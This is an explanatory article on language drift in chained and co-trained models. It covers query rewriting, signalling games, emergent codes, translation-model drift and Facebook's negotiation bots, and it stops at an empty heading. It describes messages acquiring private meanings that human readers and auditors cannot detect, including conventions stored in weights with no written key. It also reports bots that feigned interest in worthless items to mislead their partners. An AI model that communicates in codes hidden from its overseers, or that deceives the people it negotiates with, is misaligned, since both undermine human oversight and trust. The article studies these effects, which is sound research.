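# Intermediate outputs shaped for a downstream model rather than a human reader

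## Chained models and how a later stage shapes an earlier one

Many AI systems consist of several models, each working on the previous one's output. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, classes them as compound AI systems. The text passed between models often never reaches a person. Developers still train models to produce it or select among candidate texts, and they usually judge it by the whole system's final performance. Text judged this way may remain ordinary, accurate English, or it may drift away from it.

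In question answering with web search, an everyday case of chained models, a language model turns a person's question into a search query, a search engine fetches pages, and a second language model reads the pages and answers. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built this pipeline with Bing as the search engine and ChatGPT as the answering model. One of their test questions was which film from 2000 features the song "All Star". ChatGPT's own query, *movie "All Star" 2000*, brought back pages without the answer. A small model they had trained to write queries produced *2000 movie "All Star" song*, which means the same thing to a person but led to the right answer.

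The query here is a message, meaning an intermediate output that one stage of a chain (the producer) writes and a later stage (the consumer) uses. A message can also be an image or a list of numbers. For the query, the consumer is everything downstream, the search engine and the answering model together.

A model can produce an intermediate output and later use it as its own input. A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and then uses in its later steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a standard illustration in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The reasoning states that two cans of three make six, then that five and six make eleven, before the model gives its answer. Since about the end of 2024, models built for reasoning have written long chains of thought before every answer.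 Search agents write both reasoning for their own later steps and queries for a search system. The agents that *SAGE* (2026) describes alternate between the two, and a common way to train them gives a reward only when the final answer matches the reference answer.

### The objective

Let $x$ be the input, such as a question. The producer $P$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, writes a message $m$ from $x$. The consumer $C$ acts on $m$, and a reward function $R$ scores the result. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest average reward:

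$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; m \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,R(C(m))\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs and over the messages the producer might write for them. People write the questions and the reference answers, but nobody reads $m$, and the formula includes no human reader. Two queries that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is clear and the other is gibberish.

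Reward functions used in practice have more parts. Ma and colleagues added two measures of how well the answer matched the reference to a term worth +1 if the retrieved pages contained the right answer and −1 if they did not. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, subtracted half a point from the reward when the query writer split a question into more than four sub-questions. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the risk that the final answer contains invented material. None of these terms measures how a person would understand the query.

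### How selection happens

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and reward, is the most direct way to pursue the objective. For language models, the usual method is the policy gradient. The producer writes a message with some randomness, the rest of the chain runs, and the result is scored. If the score is better than expected for that input, the update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the message slightly more likely, and if it is worse, slightly less likely. Because the method doesn't require knowing why a message worked, it can train a model through a search engine whose inner workings are hidden. But it rewards the whole message at once, so it also reinforces phrases that didn't contribute to the success.

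Ma and colleagues tested their trained query writer on AmbigNQ, a set of questions reworded to remove ambiguity. Compared with using the question itself as the query, it raised the share of fetched results that contained the right answer from 76.4 to 82.2 percent. The share of exactly correct answers rose less, from 45.8 to 47.8 percent.

A developer can instead generate several candidates and keep the best. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) had GPT-3.5 summarise retrieved documents under four different prompts, then kept the summary that most helped GPT-2 predict the text that followed. If even the best summary made the prediction worse, they kept an empty string. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the outputs they had kept. Before starting reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues similarly kept only the ChatGPT-written queries that had led the answering model to the right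 answer.

Engineers also select by hand, without an algorithm. Lambert describes how laboratories "hillclimb", incrementally improving models on a set of target benchmarks. An engineer who tries five wordings of the instruction for a summarising stage and keeps the one that gives the highest end score is selecting summaries by the same criterion as the formula above.

These routes differ in how much they can change a message. Choosing among four summaries written by an ordinary language model can only return one of those four, which are all probably in ordinary English. Thousands of policy-gradient updates can gradually produce a pattern that was absent from every candidate at the start.

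### Frozen and co-trained consumers

The later model can be kept frozen while the earlier one trains. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a search model this way. The reward was the answering model's accuracy with the trained searcher's documents minus its accuracy with plain search. They trained only on questions where plain search had failed, so any reward had to come from better searching. Averaged over six question sets, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 56.1 percent with Qwen2.5-7B as the frozen answering model, and from 51.1 to 58.9 percent with an unrelated one, Claude 3 Haiku. The searcher passes on a selection of Wikipedia passages, so training can change which passages the answering model receives but not their wording. This leaves much less room for a private language than free text does.

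The frozen consumer can do tasks other than answering search questions. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same arrangement for models that write memory notes, which are rewarded according to how well a fixed model performs with the notes. The choice of consumer also affects the results. *QAgent* (2025) compared two frozen models as the source of reward for a search agent. The larger one gave higher and steadier rewards in training, but the agent trained against the smaller one generalised slightly better.

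When models in a chain are trained together, the later model changes along with the earlier one. Chen and colleagues trained a query writer, a document selector and an answering model together, all sharing the weights of one Llama-3-8B model and rewarded by the score of the final answer. This raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, from 44.7 with ordinary supervised training to 48.3. When they left one module at a time out of the training, omitting the selector lowered the score least. They think this is because the answering model had learned to cope with irrelevant documents by itself. Commercial developers also train chains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented case, with a trained coordinating model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

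A frozen language model has learned from human text, so the producer must find messages that it already handles. The producer may be able to exploit the model's quirks, but the model could not use a wholly new code. Two models that train together can settle on a convention that neither started with. The extreme case is signalling games, in which agents begin with no common language. Researchers have measured a milder form of this between pairs of translation models.

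### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Anything in training that ties messages to human language or human meaning is an anchor. The usual one is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer keeps a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning and subtracts from the reward a charge for departing from it:

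$$R_{\text{total}} = R(C(m)) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{start}}\right)$$

In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training software estimates the penalty for each token as the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give it, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.01, the penalty is $\beta \ln(0.5/0.01)$, or about $3.9\beta$. The penalty is zero for a token that is equally likely under both models. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

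In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), a model rewarded for positive film reviews, without a KL penalty to limit its drift, wrote stock praise such as "worth watching" whatever the context. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and a clutter of special characters as other symptoms of over-optimisation. Ma and colleagues included a KL penalty when training their query writer, as did Chen and colleagues.

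The penalty keeps a message close to the text that the starting model would have written, but it does not ensure that the message is true. A fluent false sentence can incur little penalty if the starting model would readily have produced it. The penalty also does not reliably stop a model from gaming its reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on models that had learned to score well with a weak automatic judge, and a stronger judge found similar gaming at every weight.

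Some developers of reasoning models leave out the penalty, though it is the most common way to keep a model close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025) drops it on the ground that a model learning long chains of thought will move far from that point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *APO* (2025) found that without the penalty, a model did better on a reasoning test through most of training but was less stable and did worse on general benchmarks. Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning limits how far a model moves, though less strongly, because it updates the model on text the model itself has just written. Lambert reviews evidence that this keeps the result closer to the starting model than training on outside examples does.

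### Four properties of a message

A message is true if what a competent person would take it to mean is correct. It is legible if that person can read and use it correctly. It is useful to this consumer if the consumer does better with it than without it, and useful to other readers if a different model or a person also does better with it. A message's transfer is the share of its usefulness that remains when the reader changes. A consumer-specific convention is a feature that helps one consumer but not other competent readers. The objective measures only usefulness to this consumer, so optimizing it favors truth, legibility and usefulness to other readers only to the extent that they correlate with it.

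Text chosen to help one model sometimes gives another model most of the same benefit. Xu and colleagues picked, for each piece of text, the retrieved sentence that most helped GPT-2 predict what followed, then gave the same sentences to larger models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT2-XL's perplexity was 19.89 with no added sentence, 16.99 with the sentences picked for GPT-2, and 16.58 with sentences picked for GPT2-XL itself. The sentences picked for GPT-2 therefore gave GPT2-XL about 88 percent of the improvement it got from sentences picked for it. For GPT-J, a larger model from another developer, the share was about 80 percent.

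*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested four question-answering models. Each did best with passages selected for its own use, second best with passages chosen by human annotators, and worst with passages selected for another model. Llama 3.1-8B answered 80.3 percent of one set of questions correctly with its own passages and 70.5 percent with the human-chosen ones. The design favours this ranking, because a passage counted as useful to a model only if the model failed without it and succeeded with it, and the study then tested the models on the same questions. If a model already knew an answer, its selection included no passages for that question, so a less informed model using that selection lacked passages it needed. Some of the gap therefore reflects what each model already knew rather than how it reads. The advantage of human-chosen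 passages over those selected for another model is harder to attribute to this design, and it suggests that text picked for people works reasonably well across models.

An invented example shows how selection can favor usefulness over truth. A producer writes three candidate summaries of a bridge inspection report, each containing ten statements. A person checks the statements against the report. A consumer then uses each summary to answer fifty questions about the bridge.

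| Candidate (invented) | Statements true as a person reads them | Questions the consumer answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 39 of 50 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 43 of 50 |

In summary A, three bearings have surface rust but still work. Summary C describes the same three bearings as "failed", which is false as a person would read it. But the consumer treats "failed" as a label for any defect, so it correctly answers questions about which parts need attention. Selecting summaries by the consumer's success therefore picks C, the least accurate of the three. Repeated over thousands of reports, this selection would train the producer to write "failed" for every patch of rust. The same rule could have picked A if the numbers in the last column had been different.

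The nearest real case again comes from Xu and colleagues, who state that their summaries are meant to help a language model with its task, not to serve human readers. They did not train for faithfulness to the documents, but they checked it by hand on thirty summaries for each of three question sets. Their trained summariser was fully faithful in 80, 83 and 67 percent of cases, while GPT-3.5, whose summaries it had learned from, scored 90, 97 and 74 percent. On two of the three sets, the trained summaries contained enough information to answer the question more often than GPT-3.5's did. These results match the pattern in the invented table, but they are weak evidence that selection caused it. The differences come to a few summaries per set, and the trained model's much smaller size could explain the extra errors without any effect of selection.

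Language drift, the movement of messages away from ordinary human usage during training, can make a message unreadable, which anyone who looks at it will notice. It can also leave a message fluent but change what it means to the consumer, as with "failed" in summary C. A person will notice that change only by checking the message against its source or against what the consumer does with it. Neither outcome follows from the objective alone. A consumer that learned from ordinary English may handle ordinary English best, in which case the reward itself keeps the producer close to it. The trained query about "All Star", for example, was still a string of plain keywords. But when the consumer is also trained, the producer can use any symbols, and nothing else anchors the messages to English, the reward gives the pair no reason to settle on English.

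## Codes that agents invent when trained from scratch

Researchers in the field of emergent communication train agents that start with no language, to see how reward shapes messages when nothing ties them to English. An agent is usually a small neural network that earns a reward for its part in a game. Most of the games are based on one that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*.

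### Lewis's signalling game

A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees the signal but not the state and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not.

The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose rain and sun are equally common, the sender can light a red or a blue lamp, and the receiver can take an umbrella or sunglasses. Each player then has four possible rules, and the table gives the average reward for each combination.

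| Sender's rule | Red: umbrella, blue: sunglasses | Red: sunglasses, blue: umbrella | Always umbrella | Always sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for rain, blue for sun | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Blue for rain, red for sun | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations earn full reward, one in which red means rain and one in which it means sun. An observer who knows only that the pair always succeeds cannot tell which code it uses. With ten states, ten signals and ten acts, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes. Lewis argued that a signal's meaning is only the convention the players settle into. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a similar result for a model that writes explanations and a second model that reconstructs data from them. Consistently swapping the words leaves the score unchanged,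 as long as the second model undoes the swap.

Players can also get stuck without communicating. If the sender always lights the red lamp and the receiver always takes the umbrella, they earn ½, and neither can do better by changing alone. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. If it rains nine days in ten, the same pair earns 0.9, so learning to communicate would gain them little. With three or more states, players can also settle on a partly informative code that lumps some states together.

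Two agents can earn full reward without sharing a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver, and the sender could not see what the receiver did. Suppose the first agent lights red for rain and the second responds with an umbrella, but when the second agent sends, it lights red for sun and the first responds with sunglasses. Every exchange succeeds, yet each agent uses red for one kind of weather and takes it to mean the other. All the populations in the study reached the best possible reward, some with mismatched readings of this kind. Those agents then failed to coordinate with new partners.

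The mismatch disappeared when at least three agents all played with one another. A third agent interprets red in only one way, so the other two must both use red for the same state. Each must then interpret the other's signals with the same code it uses to send. The shared code still looks arbitrary to a person watching.

### Signals about pictures

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained two networks to play a version of the game with photographs. The sender and receiver saw the same two pictures, drawn from 463 kinds of object such as cats, apples and cars, but only the sender was told which was the target. It sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver picked a picture. Both networks started untrained and learned only from whether the pick was right, but their input came from a separate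 network, already trained to recognise objects, that converted the pictures into numbers.

After 50,000 rounds of training, every pair succeeded 99 or 100 percent of the time. Senders with one design used up to 58 of the 100 available symbols, while those with the other used two. To see whether symbols followed human categories such as mammals or weapons, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the kinds of object by the symbol each most often received, then measured what share belonged to the most common category in their group. The highest share was 46 percent, 27 points above chance.

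The two-symbol codes must have conveyed more than the noisy split between living and non-living things that the researchers described. If one symbol had simply meant "living", the receiver would have had to guess whenever both pictures fell in the same category. With an even split between living and non-living things, it would have been right only about 75 percent of the time. For the receiver to reach 99 percent, the sender's choice of symbol had to depend on how the two pictures compared.

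Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game and tested trained agents on random noise instead of pictures. Agents trained on photographs still succeeded on 95 percent of the noise pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They could not have been naming objects, because the noise contained none. When Bouchacourt and Baroni switched which image in a noise pair was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of cases. This fits a code whose symbols mean something like "the one with more of this feature".

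The agents' internal representations supported the same conclusion. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original image data but −0.27 in the sender's representations. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Lazaridou and colleagues designed a harder version of the game to encourage human-like meanings. It gave the two agents different pictures of the same kinds of object, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. When Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt this version, only 19 of 100 training runs reached 80 percent success. The best run scored 83 percent on different pictures and 87 percent on noise. To score 83 percent, the agents must have used features that two pictures of the same kind tend to share. But their success on noise suggests that these features weren't the ones a person would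 use to name the object.

### Constraints that change the code

People describe new things by recombining known words. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) looked for conditions under which agents would do the same. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, giving 64 objects. The other agent had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each.

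The agents reached perfect reward in training under every condition, but their codes differed between conditions. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle. Such a code has no entry for objects absent from training, and the agents got both attributes right for only 25.6 percent of unseen cases.

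Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough to give each attribute and each value its own symbol, but the agents still did not use them that way. The meaning of an answer symbol depended on the question and on whether the symbol came first or second.

The agents developed a code that a person could follow only when the answering agent was limited to four symbols and lost its memory after each question. Two answers with four possible symbols each give 16 combinations, exactly the number of possible results for any two attributes, so the agents had no spare combinations to use as private names for objects. Without memory, the answering agent could not give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. The symbol X now always meant a question about colour, and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue. Accuracy on unseen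 cases rose to 74.4 percent, on a small test set of about 13 objects.

Codes that agents invent can be much longer than necessary. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a sender one of 1,000 items, some far more common than others, and had a receiver identify it from a string of up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.40 symbols long. The shortest possible code for the game averages 2.29 symbols, and the thousand most common English words average 3.68 letters when weighted by frequency. In most human languages the most common words are short, but the agents gave their longest messages to the most common items and filled many of those messages with repeated symbols.

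Chaabouni and colleagues traced the length to the receiver. Even before training, receiver networks produced more distinct internal states for these long messages than for short ones, which made the long messages easier to tell apart, and the sender faced no penalty for length. When they subtracted a penalty for each symbol from the reward, the average length fell to 7.22 and common items got shorter messages, but fewer training runs succeeded.

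### Checking that a signal is used

Agents may send messages that look informative but have no effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observed or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the other agent does.

One measure of signalling, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

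$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is how often action $a$ and message $m$ occur together. The sum is zero when messages and actions are unrelated, and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the message fully determines which of two equally common actions follows.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which both exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously, with new random payoffs each round. In games with two actions, speaker consistency, which measures how much a message reveals about the sender's next action, was 0.202. When they repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before delivery, it was still 0.198, even though the messages agents sent could no longer influence their partners. The consistency arose because the agents' networks computed messages and actions from the same internal layers. With separate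 networks for the two, it fell to 0.028.

To measure how much the receiver used the message, Lowe and colleagues changed only the message and recorded how much the receiver's action probabilities shifted. They call this the causal influence of communication. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89 percent of the two-action games and 99.9 percent of the eight-action games. Blanking a trained pair's messages is a less reliable test, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing part carried nothing useful.

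Positive listening is easy to satisfy, since one message that changes behaviour once is enough. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand" and defines a graded version. Even a strong result on both conditions would not establish what the messages mean. Bouchacourt and Baroni's signals met both, since the senders changed their symbol when the target changed and the receivers relied on it to choose. Only the noise images showed that the symbols did not name objects.

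### Agents taught human words

To tie the symbols to human language, Lazaridou and colleagues also had the sender spend half of its training steps labelling pictures with 100 ordinary object names, using the same symbols as in the game. Success in the game stayed perfect. The share of objects that belonged to the most common category for their symbol rose to 70 percent, and when the target was one of the named objects, the sender used its correct name 47 percent of the time.

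They then gave human volunteers the receiver's task, using separate images that mostly showed things not covered by the 100 names. Given the sender's word and two pictures, people chose the right picture 68 percent of the time. Chance was 50 percent and the trained receiver had been right on all of these pairs, so people achieved about a third of the receiver's gain over chance. Some of their correct choices relied on loose associations, such as "dolphin" for a stretch of sea.

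Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents a small language while the agents learned tasks such as hunting prey on a grid. A rule-based program supplied example descriptions, for instance that prey was to the north. These agents outperformed agents with invented codes on all five tasks. When Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams of agents from separate training runs, the agents taught the language still performed best. Their performance fell only moderately, while the performance of agents with invented codes fell clearly.

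Readable messages explain only part of this advantage. Agents that learned the language but could not send messages also outperformed silent agents that had not learned it, so learning the language improved how they represented their surroundings. The evidence that people could work with these agents is limited, because no human teammates took part. The researchers instead inserted messages such as "prey north" by hand and observed that the agents became more likely to move that way.

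### Codes between language models

These agents started without any human language, so their codes show what a reward permits but do not predict what a model will do after learning from billions of human sentences. Some researchers still train agents from scratch, including whole populations of them in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), but others now have language models play similar games.

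In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of commercial models to treat an invented alien's symptoms. One model could see the alien, the other had the treatment manual, and every character they exchanged used up time. The models kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round, but developed codes when they had 150 and could confer freely between rounds. In one run with GPT 5.4, "@L12gA" came to mean sounding a gentle tone at all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The messages' average perplexity under GPT-2, a model of ordinary English, rose from about 320 to 1,700.

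Both the tight limit and the conferring mattered, and two weaker open-weight models stayed close to English even with both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode the messages, but they did not test human readers. They tested new models that had watched up to ten earlier rounds but had not seen the discussions in which the pair agreed on its code. The results varied widely. Success with one GPT 5.4 code rose from 84.8 percent for the original pair to 97.0 percent after a newcomer replaced one member, while success with one Claude Opus 4.7 code fell from 93.9 to 54.5 percent.

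Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had GLM-5 describe four-letter objects to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in strings of two arbitrary symbols, such as "ggmmgmgmmmmm". The two models' weights stayed fixed while a third model rewrote each player's instructions separately, guided by whether the receiver had picked the right object. The players arrived at a shared code that also worked for new objects. Its rules were written in plain text in their instructions, so a person could use them to decode the otherwise unreadable messages. In a harder game, where the whole object had to be encoded as a single number, the players succeeded only in some runs and after changes to the method.

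Neither study changed its models' weights, so the conventions existed only in instructions and conversation history, where an auditor can look for them. Training can instead store a convention in the weights, and then there may be no written key to find.

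## English that drifts between two translation models

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tested whether models that already know English keep using it when a shared reward no longer requires it. They used two small translation models, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Every French sentence also had a human English translation, so they could measure how far the models' English had drifted.

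### The translation game

Each model first learned its own language pair from transcribed TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. They used the French and German captions for training and kept the English ones for evaluation.

For a French caption with correct German translation $g$, the producer writes an English message $m$. The consumer, $B$, then assigns a probability to the correct German, and the producer's reward is the logarithm of that probability:

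$$R = \log p_B(g \mid m)$$

A message that raises the probability of the correct German translation from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3 to the reward. The producer learned by policy gradient, and the consumer was trained with supervision to translate whatever the producer wrote, so it could adapt to any pattern that developed in the producer's messages.

Lee and colleagues tested two anchors. One is a fluency score, the log-probability that a separate language model of English gives the message:

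$$R_{\text{LM}} = \log p_B(g \mid m) + \beta_{\text{LM}} \log p_{\text{LM}}(m)$$

The other measures how well the message fits the photograph $i$, according to a model that had learned to match photographs with human captions:

$$R_{\text{G}} = \log p_B(g \mid m) + \beta_{\text{G}} \log p_{\text{G}}(i \mid m)$$

The constants $\beta$ set the weight of each anchor, and some systems used both. Neither translation model received the photograph as input.

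The English messages tended to grow very long during training, often by repeating one word, because nothing rewarded the producer for stopping. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Without the cap, length alone would have lowered the English scores.

### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, long the standard automatic score for translation, compares a system's output with a human reference. It calculates what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference ($p_1$), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words ($p_2$ to $p_4$), and combines the four shares:

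$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. A perfect match scores 100.

One reference caption reads "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". A producer trained without an anchor wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". Six of its 13 words count as matches, because BLEU credits a repeated word only as often as it appears in the reference. Two of the 12 adjacent word pairs match, as does one of the 11 three-word sequences, but none of the ten four-word sequences do. A zero for any sequence length would make the whole score zero, so researchers add up the counts over an entire test set before combining them into a score.

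BLEU measures shared wording, so a good paraphrase can score badly. A fall in BLEU also doesn't show whether the text has lost its grammar or its meaning.

### What happened to the English

The figures for jointly trained models are averages of three runs. The names in brackets are the texts the fluency model was trained on: Wikipedia articles, two sets of image captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), or all three.

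| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Consumer only, producer fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, no anchor | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, image score | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, fluency score (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, fluency score (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, fluency score (Flickr30k) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
| Both, fluency score (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
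| Both, fluency (Wikipedia) and image scores | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, fluency (MS COCO) and image scores | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Both, fluency (Flickr30k) and image scores | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| Both, fluency (all three) and image scores | 24.75 | 28.08 |
| One model, French straight to German | none | 30.73 |

Joint training without an anchor raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by more than half. Most of the German gain did not require changing the English. With the producer fixed, the consumer gained 6.1 points just by learning to translate captions instead of TED talks.

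The systems with a fluency score did better still, beating the unanchored pair by 2.4 to 3.6 points in German while keeping much more of their English. The systems therefore did not need to drift to succeed in this game, and the pair that drifted furthest had the lowest German score of all the jointly trained systems. The unanchored pair's German score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

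Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors help by narrowing the search. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 word pieces, there are roughly $10^{43}$ possible ten-piece messages, and policy gradient has to find good ones by trial and error. An anchored producer searches mostly among sentences that the consumer can already translate. Some of the gain could instead come from extra information, since two of the fluency models were trained on image captions, the same kind of text as the test. But the model trained on Wikipedia helped too, so training on captions can't explain the whole gain.

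### Broken sentences and changed words

The message ending in "table table table" has no word for a man, but the downstream model translated it into German as an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. The word "teaching" seems to have come to mean "man".

Lee and colleagues found a clearer case in another unanchored model, which used "punk" for "child". For a photograph of a child on a rock, the producer wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the consumer produced the correct German for "a child sits on a rock". No training text had linked "punk" with children, so the two models must have acquired this meaning while training together. The producer wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child".

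A reader without the photograph would have no reason to doubt "a punk is sitting on a rock", and the fluency score can't detect the error either, because it is calculated from the message alone. The sentence gets the same score whether the photograph shows a punk or a child. The score may slightly penalize "punk" because the word is rarer, but it doesn't measure whether the word is right. The image score does, because it comes from a model that learned from human captions, where "punk" tends to appear with pictures of punks. Lee and colleagues still saw some swapped words with the fluency score alone, but none when they used both scores. The image score alone improved the grammar little, as the English BLEU of 14.20 indicates.

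On a separate set of TED talks, Lee and colleagues also counted how often each producer used a word when the reference contained it. For "to", the rate was 22 percent without an anchor, 55 percent with the fluency score and 62 percent with both scores. For verbs it was 17, 18 and 26 percent, and for adjectives 32, 21 and 33 percent. The fluency score restored many function words but did almost nothing for content words. Producers trained with it also scattered quotation marks through their captions, because these marks are common in the text that fluency models learn from.

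### Facebook's negotiating bots

The problem was already known from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study from Facebook's AI laboratory in which bots bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Each bot then practised against another and was rewarded for the value of the items it won. Updating both bots during practice "led to divergence from human language", so the researchers froze the partner and gave the learner one update on the human dialogues after every four practice updates.

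In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its bots because they had invented their own language, and quoted lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me". The bots had drifted because they were being trained with no reward for keeping to English, and the researchers dealt with this by changing the training. Their study had described both the drift and the remedy in June, before the headlines. The bots they tested on people negotiated in English, and few of those people appeared to realise that they were talking to a machine.

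Freezing the partner kept the English readable, but the bots still learned habits that suited this one partner. The strongest bots, which also simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing a message, sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that opened this way usually came at the end, and the other side rarely bargained further. Lewis and colleagues think the bots had learned that this opening helps an offer succeed. People found it frustrating. They reached a deal with these bots in 57.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 76.5 percent for bots that only imitated people, though probably mainly because these bots bargained harder.

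The bots also asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave these up as a concession. These requests were fluent and used words in their normal senses, but they misled the other side about what the bot needed. An anchor to English does not prevent this, because people can also mislead in ordinary English.

### Private meanings in true sentences

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three types of drift. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one.

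Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker, trained first to write captions and then for reward, produced messages such as "it is camping camping". Its messages had an average log-probability of −442 under a language model of English, compared with −8.6 before the reward training. With a KL penalty, the average was −11.75.

Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and the scene, as when a speaker used "tree" to mean the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it with a language model that also takes the image as input.

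In pragmatic drift, the listener takes something from the message that a person would not. To estimate it, Lazaridou and colleagues compared the trained listener's success with that of human volunteers. With the "camping" speaker, the listener picked the right scene 82 percent of the time and people 62 percent (chance was 50 percent). Adding the KL penalty narrowed the gap, to 79 percent for the listener and 69 percent for people. It also repaired most of the grammar, but people still did worse than the 78 percent they reached with the original caption writer, which had received no reward training.

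Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker network to choosing among captions that people had written for the target scene. When reward training changed only the speaker's rule for choosing a caption, while the listener network also learned, the listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and people succeeded 92 percent of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed images, the listener's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent.

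In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which one was meant, but the listener picked correctly. The pair had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target image was darker. Lee and colleagues' anchors would hardly penalise this message, because it is good English and fits the picture.

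Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers against a frozen listener that had learned from informative human captions. Human success rose from 69 to 75 percent for the speaker with the KL penalty, and from 81 to 86 percent for one that chose from an unchanged caption writer's suggestions. It fell from 71 to 68 percent for a speaker that kept practising captions during reward training. So a frozen consumer that learned from human language usually helps, but not always.

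### Repeated imitation

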